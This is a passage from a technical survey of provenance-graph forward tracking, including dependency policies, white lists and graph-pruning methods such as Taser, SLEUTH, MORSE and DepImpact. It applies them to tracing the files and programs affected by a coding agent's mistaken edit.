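Some tools let the investigator limit the number of steps from the root. One marking time per node is then no longer enough. Suppose the limit is three steps and the build service writes `status.txt` at t12, after the agent's direct request. The direct route reaches B in one step and `status.txt` in two. The earliest route reaches B at t4 but uses all three steps, so a search that kept only that route would miss `status.txt`. Huang and colleagues keep both arrivals, one because it takes fewer steps and the other because it comes earlier.

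Another approach is to split each node into versions. Pasquier, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance*, create a new version of a process or file as information flows into it. In the ten-event log, `utils.py` would have one version before t3, which the editor read, and another after t3, which the build service read. Edges only lead from earlier versions to later ones, so an ordinary search with a "visited" flag gives the right answer. If the search reached B's version from t11 first, it could still reach B's version from t4.

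The disadvantage of using versions is a larger graph, since a process that reads a thousand files may need a thousand versions. Versions make the most sense if the investigator wants to use a standard graph tool that can't compare times during a search.

### Events that last

Some events last over a period of time. A program can map a file into memory and then read or change it with ordinary memory instructions, which don't appear in a log of system calls. King and Chen treat the mapping as one event that lasts from the call that creates it until the process exits. A read-only mapping gives an edge from the file to the process, a write-only mapping gives an edge from the process to the file, and a read-write mapping gives both. A child process inherits the dependencies of its parent's mappings.

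This interval can be too long because King and Chen don't record when a program removes a mapping before exiting. The search may then list files that the session didn't affect, but the extra length won't make it miss any affected files.

Log compression creates long events too. Yang and colleagues merge repeated events of the same kind between the same two nodes if they are within one second of each other. The merged event runs from the start of the first to the end of the last.

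The following example shows how the marking rule handles such events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00–14:30 | A search indexer has `utils.py` mapped for reading |
| 14:01 | The indexer writes `old.idx` |
| 14:03 | The agent's shell writes `utils.py` |
| 14:20 | The indexer writes `new.idx` |

The shell's write marks `utils.py` at 14:03. The mapping is still open, so the indexer is marked too. Its marking time is the later of 14:00 and 14:03, so `new.idx` is a descendant but `old.idx` isn't.

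Checking only neighboring pairs of events would wrongly include `old.idx`. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, an event can influence the next one along a path if it starts before the next one ends. The shell's write starts before the mapping ends, and the mapping starts before the write to `old.idx` ends, so both pairs pass, even though the indexer finished writing `old.idx` two minutes before the agent changed anything. The marking time prevents this error by applying the 14:03 limit to the whole chain. The problem doesn't arise with instantaneous events, because if each event follows the one before it, the whole chain is in order.

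The simple scan also mishandles long events. If the investigator sorts events by start time, the scan reaches the mapping at 14:00, when `utils.py` has no mark, and skips it. The indexer then never gets a mark, so the scan misses `new.idx`. Sorting by end time doesn't help, because the scan then reaches the mapping at 14:30, after it has passed the write to `new.idx`.

The solution is to sort events by start time and keep a table of those still open. Whenever a node gets a mark or an earlier marking time, the scan checks the open events that leave that node. In the example, when the scan marks `utils.py` at 14:03, it finds the open mapping and marks the indexer in time. King and Chen mirror this method in their backward search, processing events in order of end time and organizing the table of open events by target. The outward search doesn't need the table, because the index lets it find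 the mapping whenever `utils.py` is marked.

An investigator who reuses code written for timetables has to change its time test. A bus traveler has to be at the stop when the bus leaves and arrives when the journey ends, but influence can enter a mapping at any time until the mapping closes, and may come out immediately. D'Ascenzo and colleagues' test would exclude the indexer because `utils.py` had no mark when the mapping began.

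According to *mmap(2)*, the Linux manual page for the call that creates mappings, a process with a private mapping changes only its own copy of the file. If the log records that a mapping is private, the investigator can leave out the edge from the process to the file. The edge from the file to the process should stay for the whole interval, because the manual doesn't specify whether a private mapping reflects changes that other processes make to the file after the mapping begins.

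### Following influence between machines

King and colleagues extended BackTracker into BDB (Bi-directional, Distributed BackTracker). Its forward search keeps BackTracker's time thresholds but includes an event if an object affected it after that object's threshold, so the threshold works like a marking time. The earlier Repairable File Service also tracked contamination forward, but not across a network.

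Two machines' clocks may disagree, so the safest method is to compare each send with the sender's marking time, then mark the receiver with the receive time on the receiver's own clock. This way, the search never compares times from different clocks. A single scan of the combined logs is riskier because a receive can appear before its send if the receiver's clock runs slow.

Following every packet can make the graph enormous. A web server that handles many requests in one process connects each request to everything the process does afterward. King and colleagues therefore suggest several ways to choose which packets to follow first:

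- For a backward search, follow the most recent packet received by the earliest process in the graph that received one. This suits simple worms, which break into a network service and immediately start a new process.
- Follow packets that are connected to another security alert.
- Learn what an attack does on one machine, then look for the same pattern on others.
- Use information from the application, such as the ID of the email that a user is reading.

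The last method needs changes to the application. King and colleagues modified a mail server and a mail client to record message IDs. Without those changes, BDB would have to treat everything the client did as influenced by every message it had already read. AI agents that share a tool server create much the same problem.

#### The Slapper worm

King and colleagues first tested BDB on Slapper, a worm that attacks web servers. They modified the worm to look for victims on the local network first and released it among four vulnerable servers, only one of which was reachable from the internet, while a web-server benchmark created background activity. In 20 minutes, the four machines produced 95,943 objects and about 1.6 million events.

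BDB started from a suspicious process on Host D, one of the internal servers, and traced it back to the public server, Host A, and from there to a packet from outside the network. It then searched forward from Host A's web server process and found that the worm had also contacted Hosts B and C. On both, the activity that followed matched the pattern BDB had learned during the backward search, so it identified them as infected.

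The backward and forward graphs for all the infected machines contained 171 objects and 251 events in total, few enough for someone to check by hand. But the pattern matching worked because a worm does much the same thing on every machine. An agent's wrong edit might break a build on one server and end up in a backup on another, with no pattern in common.

#### An attack across 12 hosts

In a harder test, King and colleagues attacked a network of 12 hosts by hand, breaking into five of them one at a time through weaknesses in web, FTP and file-sharing servers. Simulated users downloaded, unpacked and compiled source code throughout the 20-minute test, which produced 814,262 objects, about 6.6 million events and more than 2 GB of network traffic.

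This time BDB used alerts from Snort, a program that looks for signs of attack in network traffic, to decide which packets to follow. Starting from a backdoor process on one host, it traced the attack back through a second host to the public web server, then searched forward and found all five compromised hosts. It highlighted 420 objects and 19 packets, and the whole analysis took less than 45 seconds. Snort also flagged seven packets from failed break-in attempts, but these didn't lead BDB to any uncompromised hosts.

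BDB used Snort to choose which packets to follow, so the 420 objects that remained don't indicate how large an unfiltered forward search would have been. The same method would probably miss most of the damage from an ordinary agent mistake. For example, when a backup program sends a wrong tax rate to an archive server, the traffic looks normal, so Snort is unlikely to flag it.

King and Chen expected large results to be a bigger problem for forward tracking than for backward tracking. If an intruder changes the password file, every user who logs in afterward reads it, so the search marks every file those users then modify. An agent could cause the same problem by accident if it edited a settings file that every new shell reads.

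## Choosing which events pass influence on

A settings file that every new shell reads could put much of a machine on the list. The investigator can limit this by changing the dependency rules, which determine which kinds of event pass a mark on, and in which direction. Even in the ten-event log, ignoring file reads cuts the list from eight descendants to three, though only one of the eight, `other.bin`, doesn't belong there.

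### Taser's five policies

Taser, the 2005 recovery system, offers several sets of rules, from cautious to permissive. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System*, by Goel, Po and colleagues, treats a file's content, names and attributes (owner and permissions) as separate objects, each with its own mark. A set of rules can therefore follow reads of one and ignore reads of another.

| Event | Edge | Policies that follow it |
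|---|---|---|
| A process starts another | Process → process | All five |
| A process signals another, or shares data with it through a pipe or memory | Process → process | Conservative |
| A process changes a file's content, name or attributes | Process → file | All five |
| A process executes a file | File → process | All five |
| A process reads a file's attributes | File → process | Conservative, NoI |
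| A process reads a file's name | File → process | Conservative, NoI, NoIA |
| A process reads a file's content | File → process | Conservative, NoI, NoIA, NoIAN |
| A process writes to a socket | Process → socket | All five |
| A process reads from a socket | Socket → process | All five |

The letters after "No" show what a policy ignores: messages between processes (I), attributes (A), names (N) and contents (C).

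Some of these events pass on very little influence. *Determining Intrusion Activity for File-System Recovery* (Po, 2005) gives the example of the signal that a parent process gets when its child exits, which is part of normal activity and a poor reason to mark the parent. Agent-Warden marks the parent when a child exits, and Cui and colleagues accept that this may cause false positives. If a build service starts a new compiler for each job, that rule would pass one job's mark to the service and then to every later compiler.

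A process that opens `/home/dev/payroll/tax.c` reads the name of every folder in the path, so if the agent created the `payroll` folder, NoI and NoIA mark every process that later opens anything inside it. NoIAN avoids this, but it would miss the effect if the agent introduced a wrong tax rate by renaming an old file, `tax_2023.c`, to `tax.c`. The agent changed only the file's name, so the content is unmarked, and the build service could read it without being marked.

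Ignoring attributes has a similar risk. If the agent makes a private file readable by everyone, the search won't mark a program that could read the file only because of that change.

NoIANC ignores reads of content as well, so in the payroll case it stops at `tax.c` and misses the new payroll program. It still follows the execution of a marked file, but this misses some scripts, because a command like `python job.py` executes Python and only reads `job.py`.

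To apply any of these policies to a raw log, the investigator has to break each system call into the simpler events in the table. Po breaks a single rename into up to six steps. When `sed` renames its temporary file to `tax.c`, the rename reads the names and attributes along both paths, removes the old name `tax.c`, deletes the old file if it has no other name, removes the temporary name, and creates the name `tax.c` for the new file.

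### Letting a mark end

In the basic search, a process keeps its mark until it exits. Taser can end the mark earlier by dividing an object's life into dependency intervals. A mark from one interval doesn't carry over into the next.

A server process starts a new interval when it reads from a different client's connection, because it has probably begun unrelated work. Any other process has a single interval, from start to exit. A file's content starts a new interval when a program completely overwrites it, and a filename's interval ends when someone removes the name.

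Taser therefore has to recognize servers, which is difficult because a web server may start a helper program that uses the same client connection. Po counts a process as a server only if a remote machine opened the connection and the process's parent doesn't read from or write to that connection.

Intervals also complicate the forward pass, which keeps only the earliest marking time for each node. If a mark can end, the node may get another mark later, and the search must keep both. The simplest solution is to treat each interval as a separate node, much like the node versions that Pasquier and colleagues use.

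A search that ends a file's mark when a program overwrites it can miss an affected file if it also ignores reads. Suppose a code formatter reads `tax.c`, empties it and writes the text back with neater spacing and the same wrong rate. If the search follows reads of file content, it marks the formatter and then marks the file again when the formatter writes to it. NoIANC ignores the read, so the formatter has no mark and the rewritten file appears clean.

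Splitting by connection wouldn't help with a build service that checks a folder for changed files. The service has no client connections, so Taser would give it one interval for as long as it runs. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, take a more general approach and divide a long-running program's execution into smaller units. But Ma, Zhai and colleagues point out that such methods depend on finding the program's event-handling loops, which often produces a cluttered, low-level graph. These methods also need training runs to learn when one unit passes data to another through memory.

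Ma and colleagues split a program by high-level task instead, which for a build service would mean one unit per job. Their method requires changes to the program. *HADES* (2024) describes a coarser split by login session, which can also reduce false dependencies between machines. Splitting by session would separate two developers' work on a shared server but not two agents running under the same account.

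### White lists

A white list names files that can receive a mark but can't pass it on. If the agent writes to a white-listed file, that file still appears among the descendants, but processes that read it later don't. Taser's default white list contains shell history files, the system's login records, and device files such as `/dev/null`.

A white list applies to a particular file, whereas a policy applies to every event of one kind. BackTracker's list of ignored files works much like a white list and carries the same risk of removing a real link.

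### How the policies performed

Goel and colleagues tested Taser on a server that ran a photo-album website for about a week, with simulated visitors browsing and changing albums. They staged four attacks and two administrator mistakes. For each, they manually examined every file that had changed since the incident to work out the correct recovery actions. For runs of Taser a week after the incident, the table shows how many legitimate operations each policy wrongly marked, followed by how many tainted operations it missed.

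| Scenario | Correct actions | NoI | NoIAN | NoIANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker stores illegal pictures | 507 | 7, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Attacker deletes source code | 739 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Students alter and copy grades | 167 | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Attacker deletes database records | 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Administrator installs software in the wrong folder | 350 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
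| Administrator sets a weak password | 39 | 11, 0 | 11, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Total after a week | 1,805 | 23, 0 | 11, 2 | 0, 6 |
| Total after a day | 1,805 | 16, 0 | 11, 0 | 0, 3 |

Goel and colleagues reported no results for the Conservative policy because Taser's analyzer didn't yet handle messages between processes. They also left out NoIA, whose preliminary results resembled NoI's. For comparison, restoring a snapshot from just before the incident would have undone between 2,557 and 5,338 legitimate operations after a week, depending on the scenario.

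NoIANC's recall over all six scenarios was above 99%, which makes it look better than it is. In the database scenario, the attacker added a login key to the server and returned six hours later to delete records. NoIANC ignored the login program's read of the key file, so it did not connect the second visit to the first and missed two of the three recovery actions, a recall of 33%.

NoI's errors came mostly from names. In the software scenario, the installer created a plugins folder, and the administrator later saved an unrelated PDF plugin there. NoI marked the plugin, so Taser would have deleted it.

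The dependency intervals mattered more than the choice of policy in the weak-password scenario, in which an attacker guessed the password and uploaded pictures to the website. With one interval per connection, NoI and NoIAN each marked 11 legitimate operations after a day. With one interval per web server process, they each marked 415, and even NoIANC marked 125. They would have marked even more if the web server hadn't regularly replaced its processes.

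The white lists need more skepticism because they can hide part of an attack. In two scenarios, analysis with the default list produced so many wrong marks that Goel and colleagues added files to the list and ran the analysis again. One of those files was the password file. The illegal-pictures attacker had changed it to create an account, and every later login read it. Two days later the attacker used that account to add two more pictures. NoIAN and NoIANC missed them because the white list had cut the connection through the password file. NoI found them only because the attacker's second session opened a marked folder.

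These results therefore show what Taser can do after an expert has adjusted it to the incident. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) scored the same scenarios more harshly and found that no policy fully repaired the illegal-pictures or database attacks. Goel and colleagues report no errors for the database under NoI and NoIAN, but say they couldn't recover the legitimate records that clients wrote after the attacker's second visit. Kim probably counts those lost records as errors.

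There is also reason to expect NoIANC to do worse on a coding agent's mistakes. The attackers and administrators in Taser's tests did most of their damage directly, by downloading, installing or deleting hundreds of files, and every policy follows those writes. A wrong tax rate written by an agent does most of its damage after another program reads it.

### The choices applied to the ten-event log

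The ten-event log contains the kind of indirect damage that Taser's scenarios mostly lack.

| Rules | Listed | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 100% |
| White-list the log file L | 6 | 5 | 83% | 71% |
| Ignore file reads | 3 | 3 | 100% | 43% |
| Split the build service by job | 7 | 7 | 100% | 100% |

White-listing L makes both figures worse. L stays on the list, but the search no longer reaches the backup program K or `archive.tar`, which both belong there. `other.bin` also stays, because its mark came through the build service. A white list improves precision only if the items it removes are mostly false positives.

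Ignoring file reads leaves S, `utils.py` and L, the shell the agent started and the two files it wrote. All three belong on the list, but the compiled program is missing. NoI and NoIAN would give the same eight items as the basic rules, because the log has no messages between processes and no separate reads of names or attributes.

Splitting the build service works best because it removes the cause of the one false dependency. The service read `utils.py` and wrote `app.bin` in one job, and wrote `other.bin` in another. The ten events don't show where the first job ended, so the investigator would need the build service's log. The perfect score also depends on the jobs being separate. If the second job had reused something that the first had compiled from `utils.py`, `other.bin` would belong on the list and the split would miss it.

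### Shared objects in agent work

On a developer's machine, a few shared files and services probably cause most of the false dependencies. The investigator can follow such an object as usual, stop at it (as a white list does), or split it into smaller parts.

| Shared object | What to do | What this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shell history | Stop at it | Someone recalls one of the agent's commands and runs it again |
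| Package cache | Follow the packages, stop at the shared index | A changed index entry leads a later install to a different package |
| Git's object store | Split it by commit | Someone copies the agent's change into a new commit |
| Database file | Split it by row or transaction | A program reads a wrong row and uses it to calculate another |
| Build server | Split it by job | One job reuses another's cached results |
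| Language server | Stop at it | An automatic edit carries the agent's change into other files |

A package cache keeps downloaded software so that later installs are faster. If the agent downloaded a harmful package, the investigator needs to find every project that later installed the cached copy. White-listing the whole cache because many programs read it would hide those installs. When a cache stores each package in its own file, as many do, following those files creates few false dependencies.

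Git stores each version of a file in a code project as an object, and from time to time it packs many objects into one large file. After that, the system-call log may show only that a Git command read the pack, not whether it used the agent's version of `tax.c`. Git's commit history is more useful because it can show which branches contain the agent's commit. But if a developer copies the change with Git's cherry-pick command, the copy gets a new commit ID, and the investigator has to search for the changed text instead.

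A database has the same problem on a larger scale, because the system-call log shows reads and writes of the database's files but not which rows they involved. Goel and colleagues say that Taser would need a transactional database's recovery logs to repair it properly. Even with those logs, tracking each row separately can miss real influence. If the agent changed one employee's salary and a nightly job then stored the department's total, the error would also be in the row that holds the total.

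A language server is a background program that reads a whole project and gives the code editor suggestions and error messages. It may run for days and read every source file, so following it could mark everything the developer edits as affected. It usually communicates with the editor through a pipe, where tracking stops under NoI and the more permissive policies. Before relying on this cutoff, the investigator should check whether the developer used the server to rename a function across the project after the agent's change.

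#### Checking whether a read mattered

If a shared file connects the agent to something important, the investigator can test that connection instead of applying a general rule. Kim's recovery system, Retro, can rerun just the function that looks up a user in the password file. If the function returns the same entry as before, the rest of the login doesn't need repair. In one real attack, the intruder changed the main administrator's password. Retro reduced the number of processes to repair from 430 to 1 by checking whether the inputs that later programs used had changed.

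In *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, Shafique, Po and Goel test whether a dependency is real by replaying the whole session. They replay it several times with the changed file to see how much its system calls normally vary, then once with the file as it was before the change. The dependency counts as real if the last replay has both less in common with the original session and more differences from it than the earlier replays did.

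The researchers tried this on a staged attack in which Taser would have marked all four later sessions by default. The test correctly identified the attacker's two sessions as dependent and the two legitimate ones as independent. Because they tried only one attack and did the replays by hand, this is better evidence that the idea can work than that it works reliably.

Builds are easier to replay than login sessions. The investigator could rebuild `other.bin` using the old `utils.py`, and if the result is identical, remove `other.bin` from the list. A difference is harder to interpret, because some builds include the current time in their output.

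### Weighing extra items against missed ones

An extra item on the list takes time to check, and if a tool undoes changes automatically, as Taser's repair step does, the extra item may also lead it to delete a colleague's work. If an item is missed, the damage stays in place, and the investigator won't know from the list to look for it. Missing one link can also leave everything beyond it off the list, as happened with K and `archive.tar` when L was white-listed.

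In Taser's results after a day, NoI had 16 extra items and missed none, while NoIANC had no extra items and missed 3. These results suggest that NoI is the better choice if a missed item is more than about five times as harmful as an extra one. That is likely the case for a wrong tax rate and almost certainly the case for a stolen login key.

Extra items matter more when the purpose is to decide who is responsible. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more harm than an explicit "unknown", since one agent can be blamed for what another did.

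Goel and colleagues recommend running several policies and comparing the resulting lists. Items that appear on every list are probably right, so people only have to check the rest. In their tests, people would have had to check 19 items across all six scenarios after a day, or 29 after a week. The extra runs add little time, because fetching events from the database takes about 80% of the analysis time and one fetch can serve every policy.

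Comparing policies works less well for the ten-event log. The basic rules and the rule that ignores reads disagree about five of the eight items, and four of those five belong in the results. Comparison also can't reveal an item that all the policies miss, for example because they share a white list. Shafique and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Taser, later acknowledged that checking whether a policy gives correct results may take significant human effort.

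The best policy depends on what the list is for:

- **Triage:** NoIANC gives a short list of what the agent's own processes changed, which is enough to judge whether the incident is serious. The investigator should treat it as a minimum, and follow reads as soon as a changed file turns out to be one that other programs use.
- **Undo:** NoIAN is a good starting point, with long-running services split by job or connection. It follows the agent's text into compiled programs and copies without marking everything in a folder that the agent created. Before reverting anything, someone should check the items that NoIANC doesn't list, and also look for files that the agent renamed or whose permissions it changed.
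- **Security response:** The Conservative policy is safest if the log records messages between processes, and NoI if it doesn't. Password files, login keys and package caches should stay off the white list, because an attacker can use them to return or to spread.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that blocks forbidden actions by coding agents, takes a similarly cautious approach. A process that reads a file of secrets gets a label, which passes to its child processes and to the files it writes, and by default nothing removes it. ActPlane can then stop any labeled process from connecting to the internet. But labels build up in a long session until they block harmless work. The paper suggests starting a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels.

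## Cutting down a result that is too large

Even with well-chosen dependency rules, a forward search can return far more than anyone can check. In *PROGQL*, Shao, Zou and colleagues (2025) investigated 14 staged attacks with a query system they built for provenance graphs. Their forward searches returned 203,659 edges on average, and two returned more than a million.

Three very large results account for most of that average. The median was about 25,000 edges, and five searches returned fewer than 1,500. Every search started from 1 to 30 nodes that the researchers' scoring method had ranked as likely origins of the attack. The three largest results came from logs that cover several days, even though the researchers had limited their searches to the day of the attack.

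Analysts want much smaller graphs. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers who handle endpoint security products put the ideal size of a provenance graph at about 10 to 100 edges.

But a long list can be correct. In one of Taser's test scenarios, a full repair took 739 actions, so a list of 100 items would have left most of the damage in place. The investigator has to make such a list easier to read without dropping anything from it. Most published methods for shrinking these graphs are instead designed to explain an attack in as few steps as possible.

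Hiding unchanged files made BackTracker's graphs much smaller, but it doesn't help a forward search, which never marks unchanged files.

### Stopping at trusted programs

*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reconstructs attacks from audit logs as they happen. Its forward search uses tags to decide which edges to follow. A trust tag is "benign authentic" for material from a verified source, "benign" for unverified material that is probably harmless, and "unknown" for everything else. A confidentiality tag ranges from "public" to "secret". By default, an output gets the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality of its inputs.

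Each process has two trust tags, one for the code it runs and one for the data it has read. If a trusted text editor opens a file from an unknown website, the editor's data tag drops to "unknown" but its code tag stays "benign".

The search gives every edge a weight, adds up the weights along each path, and leaves out any node whose total exceeds a threshold that the investigator sets. An edge has a weight of 0 if it carries secret data to an unknown process or network connection, and 1 if it joins two nodes that already have "unknown" tags. An edge to a node with benign tags has a high weight.

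In the ten-event log, suppose a high cost is 10, the threshold is 5, and the investigator tags the agent and its shell as unknown. The build service B and the backup program K run trusted code.

| Item | Last edge on the path | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Unknown to unknown | 1 | Kept |
| `utils.py` and L | Unknown to unknown | 2 | Kept |
| B and K | Unknown to trusted code | 12 | Left out |
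| `app.bin`, `other.bin` and `archive.tar` | From B or K | 12 or more | Left out |

The search keeps three of the eight descendants, with 100% precision and 43% recall, the same result as ignoring file reads. Any threshold high enough to include `app.bin` also includes the one wrong item, `other.bin`, because both files are the same distance from the root.

Hossain and colleagues tested SLEUTH on eight attacks by a team working for DARPA, the US defense research agency. They report that plain forward searches produced graphs with as many as millions of edges, and that their refined search made the graphs 100 to 500 times smaller. On one Linux machine, 79 hours of activity produced 38.5 million events. A forward search with a single trust tag left about 5.3 million of them. Using separate tags for code and data reduced the number to about 13,000, and further simplification reduced it to 130.

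Those simplifications merge processes with the same name, combine repeated events, and remove log, cache and temporary files that no suspicious node depends on. In the payroll case, removing those files could hide a log that contains the wrong tax rate.

SLEUTH's final graphs contained 174 of the key files, programs and connections in the attackers' own records and missed two. The filters had removed the two missing files because nobody had marked them as sensitive, and both came back once the researchers marked them. This is a good result for reconstructing an attack, but the test counted only items important to the attackers' plan, so it doesn't measure how many of the other affected files SLEUTH found.

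The larger problem is that trustworthy code can spread a mistake. The build service and the backup job are both working correctly when they put the wrong tax rate into the payroll program and the archive.

#### Marks that fade

Even for attacks, SLEUTH's cuts don't always make the result small enough. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, describes a ransomware test in which a plain forward search returned tens of thousands of nodes and SLEUTH's method still left more than 3,000. Their newer system, MORSE, gradually reduces suspicion as it passes through trusted programs.

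MORSE gives data an integrity score from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (trusted), and by default its forward search doesn't visit nodes that score above 0.5. After a trusted process reads suspicious data, its own score gradually recovers toward 0.75. If the starting score is *v*₀ and the decay rate is *d*, the score after *n* periods is

*vₙ* = *v*₀*dⁿ* + 0.75(1 − *dⁿ*)

If a process starts at 0 and *d* is 0.5, its score passes 0.5 in the second period. Anything it writes after that no longer counts as suspicious. MORSE also adds a fixed amount to the score each time a trusted process writes to a file or connection.

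Suppose that amount is 0.25 and `tax.c` scores 0.1. The backup job reads the file and sends it over a connection, which scores 0.35. The archive server receives it and writes the archive, which scores 0.60. The search therefore leaves out the archive, even though it contains an exact copy of the agent's mistake.

These two rules made MORSE's graphs 35 times smaller, and Hossain and colleagues say they missed no significant attacker activity. They argue that long chains are unlikely because malware must exploit a fresh weakness each time it passes through a trusted program. That argument doesn't apply to a wrong tax rate, which can pass through trusted programs without exploiting anything. The ransomware test also included a routine backup that copied the attacker's files. Hossain and colleagues count it as harmless background activity, but someone cleaning up after an agent would want it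 on the list.

### Searching from both ends

*Back-Propagating System Dependency Impact for Attack Investigation*, by Fang, Gao and colleagues, presents DepImpact, a tool for explaining a single point of interest, such as an alert about a suspicious file. DepImpact combines a backward search with a forward one. Minos and SherAgent outperformed it at backward tracking.

DepImpact first searches backward from the point of interest and merges repeated edges. It then measures three things about each edge *e*. If *s* is the amount of data, *t* is the time in seconds, *p* is the event at the point of interest, and *v* is the node that the edge leads to, the measures are:

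- **Data:** 1 / (|*sₑ* − *sₚ*| + 0.0001)
- **Time:** ln(1 + 1 / |*tₑ* − *tₚ*|)
- **Degree:** the number of edges out of *v*, divided by the number of edges into *v*

An edge that moved the same number of bytes as the point of interest scores 10,000 for data, while one whose byte count differs by 1,000 scores about 0.001. For time, an edge one second away scores 0.69 and one 100 seconds away scores about 0.01.

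To combine the measures, DepImpact first uses a clustering algorithm to sort the edges into two groups. It then calculates the weighted sum of the measures that best separates the groups, and assumes the smaller group contains the attack. Finally, it scales the results so that the weights of the edges leaving each node add up to 1.

Next, DepImpact passes scores backward through the graph. The point of interest has a score of 1. For every other node, DepImpact multiplies the weight of each outgoing edge by the score of the node it leads to, then adds the results. If a process has one edge of weight 0.8 to a node that scores 1 and another of weight 0.2 to a node that scores 0.5, its score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

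DepImpact uses the scores to rank entry nodes, which are nodes with no incoming edges, such as a website that a program downloaded a file from. It searches forward from the top few until it reaches the point of interest, then keeps only the edges that appear in both the backward and forward graphs.

Across 15 attacks, this reduced graphs of about a million edges to an average of 234, few enough for an analyst to read, without losing any of the edges that Fang and colleagues had identified as critical to the attack. About 96% of the remaining edges were still unnecessary, since the average attack had only nine critical edges.

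#### Later tests of DepImpact

DepImpact did much worse in tests by other teams. *SPARSE* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DepImpact's graphs contained 2,473 unnecessary edges on average and took almost two hours to produce. Shao and colleagues found an average of 85,101 unnecessary edges across 13 attacks, and DepImpact ran out of memory on a 14th. In one case that Fang's team had reduced to 52 edges, DepImpact left 797,513 in Shao's test.

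Shao's team probably knew how to run DepImpact well, even though it was a rival tool, because Xusheng Xiao worked on both DepImpact and ProGQL. They attribute the difference to the length of the logs, since DepImpact could not limit its search to the day of the attack.

With that limit and a filter for unmodified system libraries, ProGQL's own intersections averaged about 180 edges and included every critical edge. However, the researchers already knew which edges were critical, and they kept adding entry nodes until they had found them all or the graph became too large. A real investigator wouldn't know when to stop, so the perfect recall is weaker evidence than it seems.

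### Why a blast radius can't use the intersection

The intersection works because the investigator knows where the attack ended up. Suppose the investigator chooses `app.bin` as the point of interest in the ten-event log. The forward search from the agent and the backward search from `app.bin` share four descendants: S, `utils.py`, B and `app.bin`. Keeping only these removes the false dependency, `other.bin`, but also L, K and `archive.tar`, because none of them contributed to `app.bin`. Precision is 100% and recall is 57%.

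The intersection step that left ProGQL with about 180 edges can't narrow a blast radius, because it needs a specific end point and any descendant could be damaged. Repeating the step with each descendant as the point of interest and combining the results would rebuild the original forward graph, since every edge in that graph leads to some descendant and would remain in at least one intersection.

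Intersection is still useful for explaining an item already on the list. If an administrator asks why the search listed `archive.tar`, an intersection shows the path from the agent's shell through the log file and the backup program.

Most newer methods also depend on an end point. In their 2026 paper on Minos, Wang and colleagues define the goal as a small graph of events that led to the point of interest and are relevant to the attack. A file the attacker damaged along the way doesn't belong in that graph unless it helped cause the alert.

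SPARSE comes closer to forward tracking because it marks processes and files as suspicious as events arrive, starting from network connections that aren't on a list of trusted ones. In tests by Ying and colleagues, the suspicious graph had about 417 edges, compared with 227,589 in an ordinary backward graph. But that count covers only edges related to the point of interest, so it doesn't show how much SPARSE marked in total. SPARSE then scores whole paths by their influence on the point of interest, which leaves about 113 edges.

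*CONnecting The EXtra doTS (CONTEXTS)*, by Mohammadi, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues, uses information from outside the graph. The tool looks up the detection rule behind an alert and public descriptions of vulnerabilities that could have caused it. It then searches the graph for matching events, such as an unusual combination of system calls, and keeps the region that connects them to the alert. It found all the attack activity in 19 of 20 attacks. In one example, running it before an existing pruning method cut false positives from more than 150,000 to fewer than ten.

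An agent that enters the wrong tax rate doesn't trigger a detection rule, and no vulnerability database lists the mistake. The agent's tool-call log could provide similar clues about what the agent did directly, but not about the build service or the backup job, which don't appear in the log.

### What score, time and step limits remove

Without an end point, the investigator might try to keep only the edges with high weights. Shao's team tested this on their backward graphs, using DepImpact's three measures and dropping every edge with a weight below 0.5. The average graph shrank from 3,623 edges to 685 but lost 43% of its critical edges. The loss ranged from 0% in one attack to 100% in another.

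The researchers applied this filter after the search had finished. Applying it during a forward search could also lose everything beyond each dropped edge.

The measures also suit some kinds of damage better than others. Suppose the investigator compares each edge with the agent's edit instead of with an alert. A copy is the same size as the original, so copying a file scores well for data. Compiling doesn't preserve size, so if `tax.c` is 8 kilobytes and the payroll program is 2 megabytes, the edge from the build service to the program scores close to zero. The backup job runs about 12 hours after the edit, so it scores almost nothing for time.

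Limits on time and distance are easier to understand, but they can remove the same items. If the investigator limits the payroll search to the day of the session, it ends at midnight and misses the backup at 02:00. In the ten-event log, a limit of three steps would miss both `app.bin` and `archive.tar`, which are four steps from the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that limiting path length can leave out part of an attack. An investigator who needs such a limit to get any result should state that limit at the top of the list.

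### Merging repeated events

An investigator can often make the graph much smaller without removing any files or processes. Programs usually read and write files in many small pieces, and each piece produces a separate event. The backward graphs that Fang's team built had about 17 edges per node.

How much merging helps depends on the log. Merging edges that were close together in time reduced ProGQL's backward graphs from about 171,000 edges to 3,623 on average. Nearly all of the benefit came from the nine attacks the researchers staged themselves. In the five cases from DARPA's datasets, the number of edges didn't change.

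Merging events after the search is harmless because the nodes in the result are already determined, but merging them beforehand produces long events that can create false dependencies.

Hossain, Wang and colleagues, in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, show how to discard events before the search and prove that this preserves the results. They divide each node into versions, as Pasquier and colleagues do. Before recording an event from one node to another, their program checks whether the source's current version already has an edge to the target. If it does, the program discards the event because it can't add any influence. If a shell writes to a log file many times without reading anything new, the program keeps only the first write. If the shell then reads another file, the program also keeps its next write to the log.

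This reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for an earlier method that looked only at each node's immediate neighbors. For forward searches, the proof covers those that start when something new has just influenced the starting node. A newly created agent process meets this condition. A second session in an old process might not, and the search could then mix up the two sessions' files. In that case, the investigator should search the original events.

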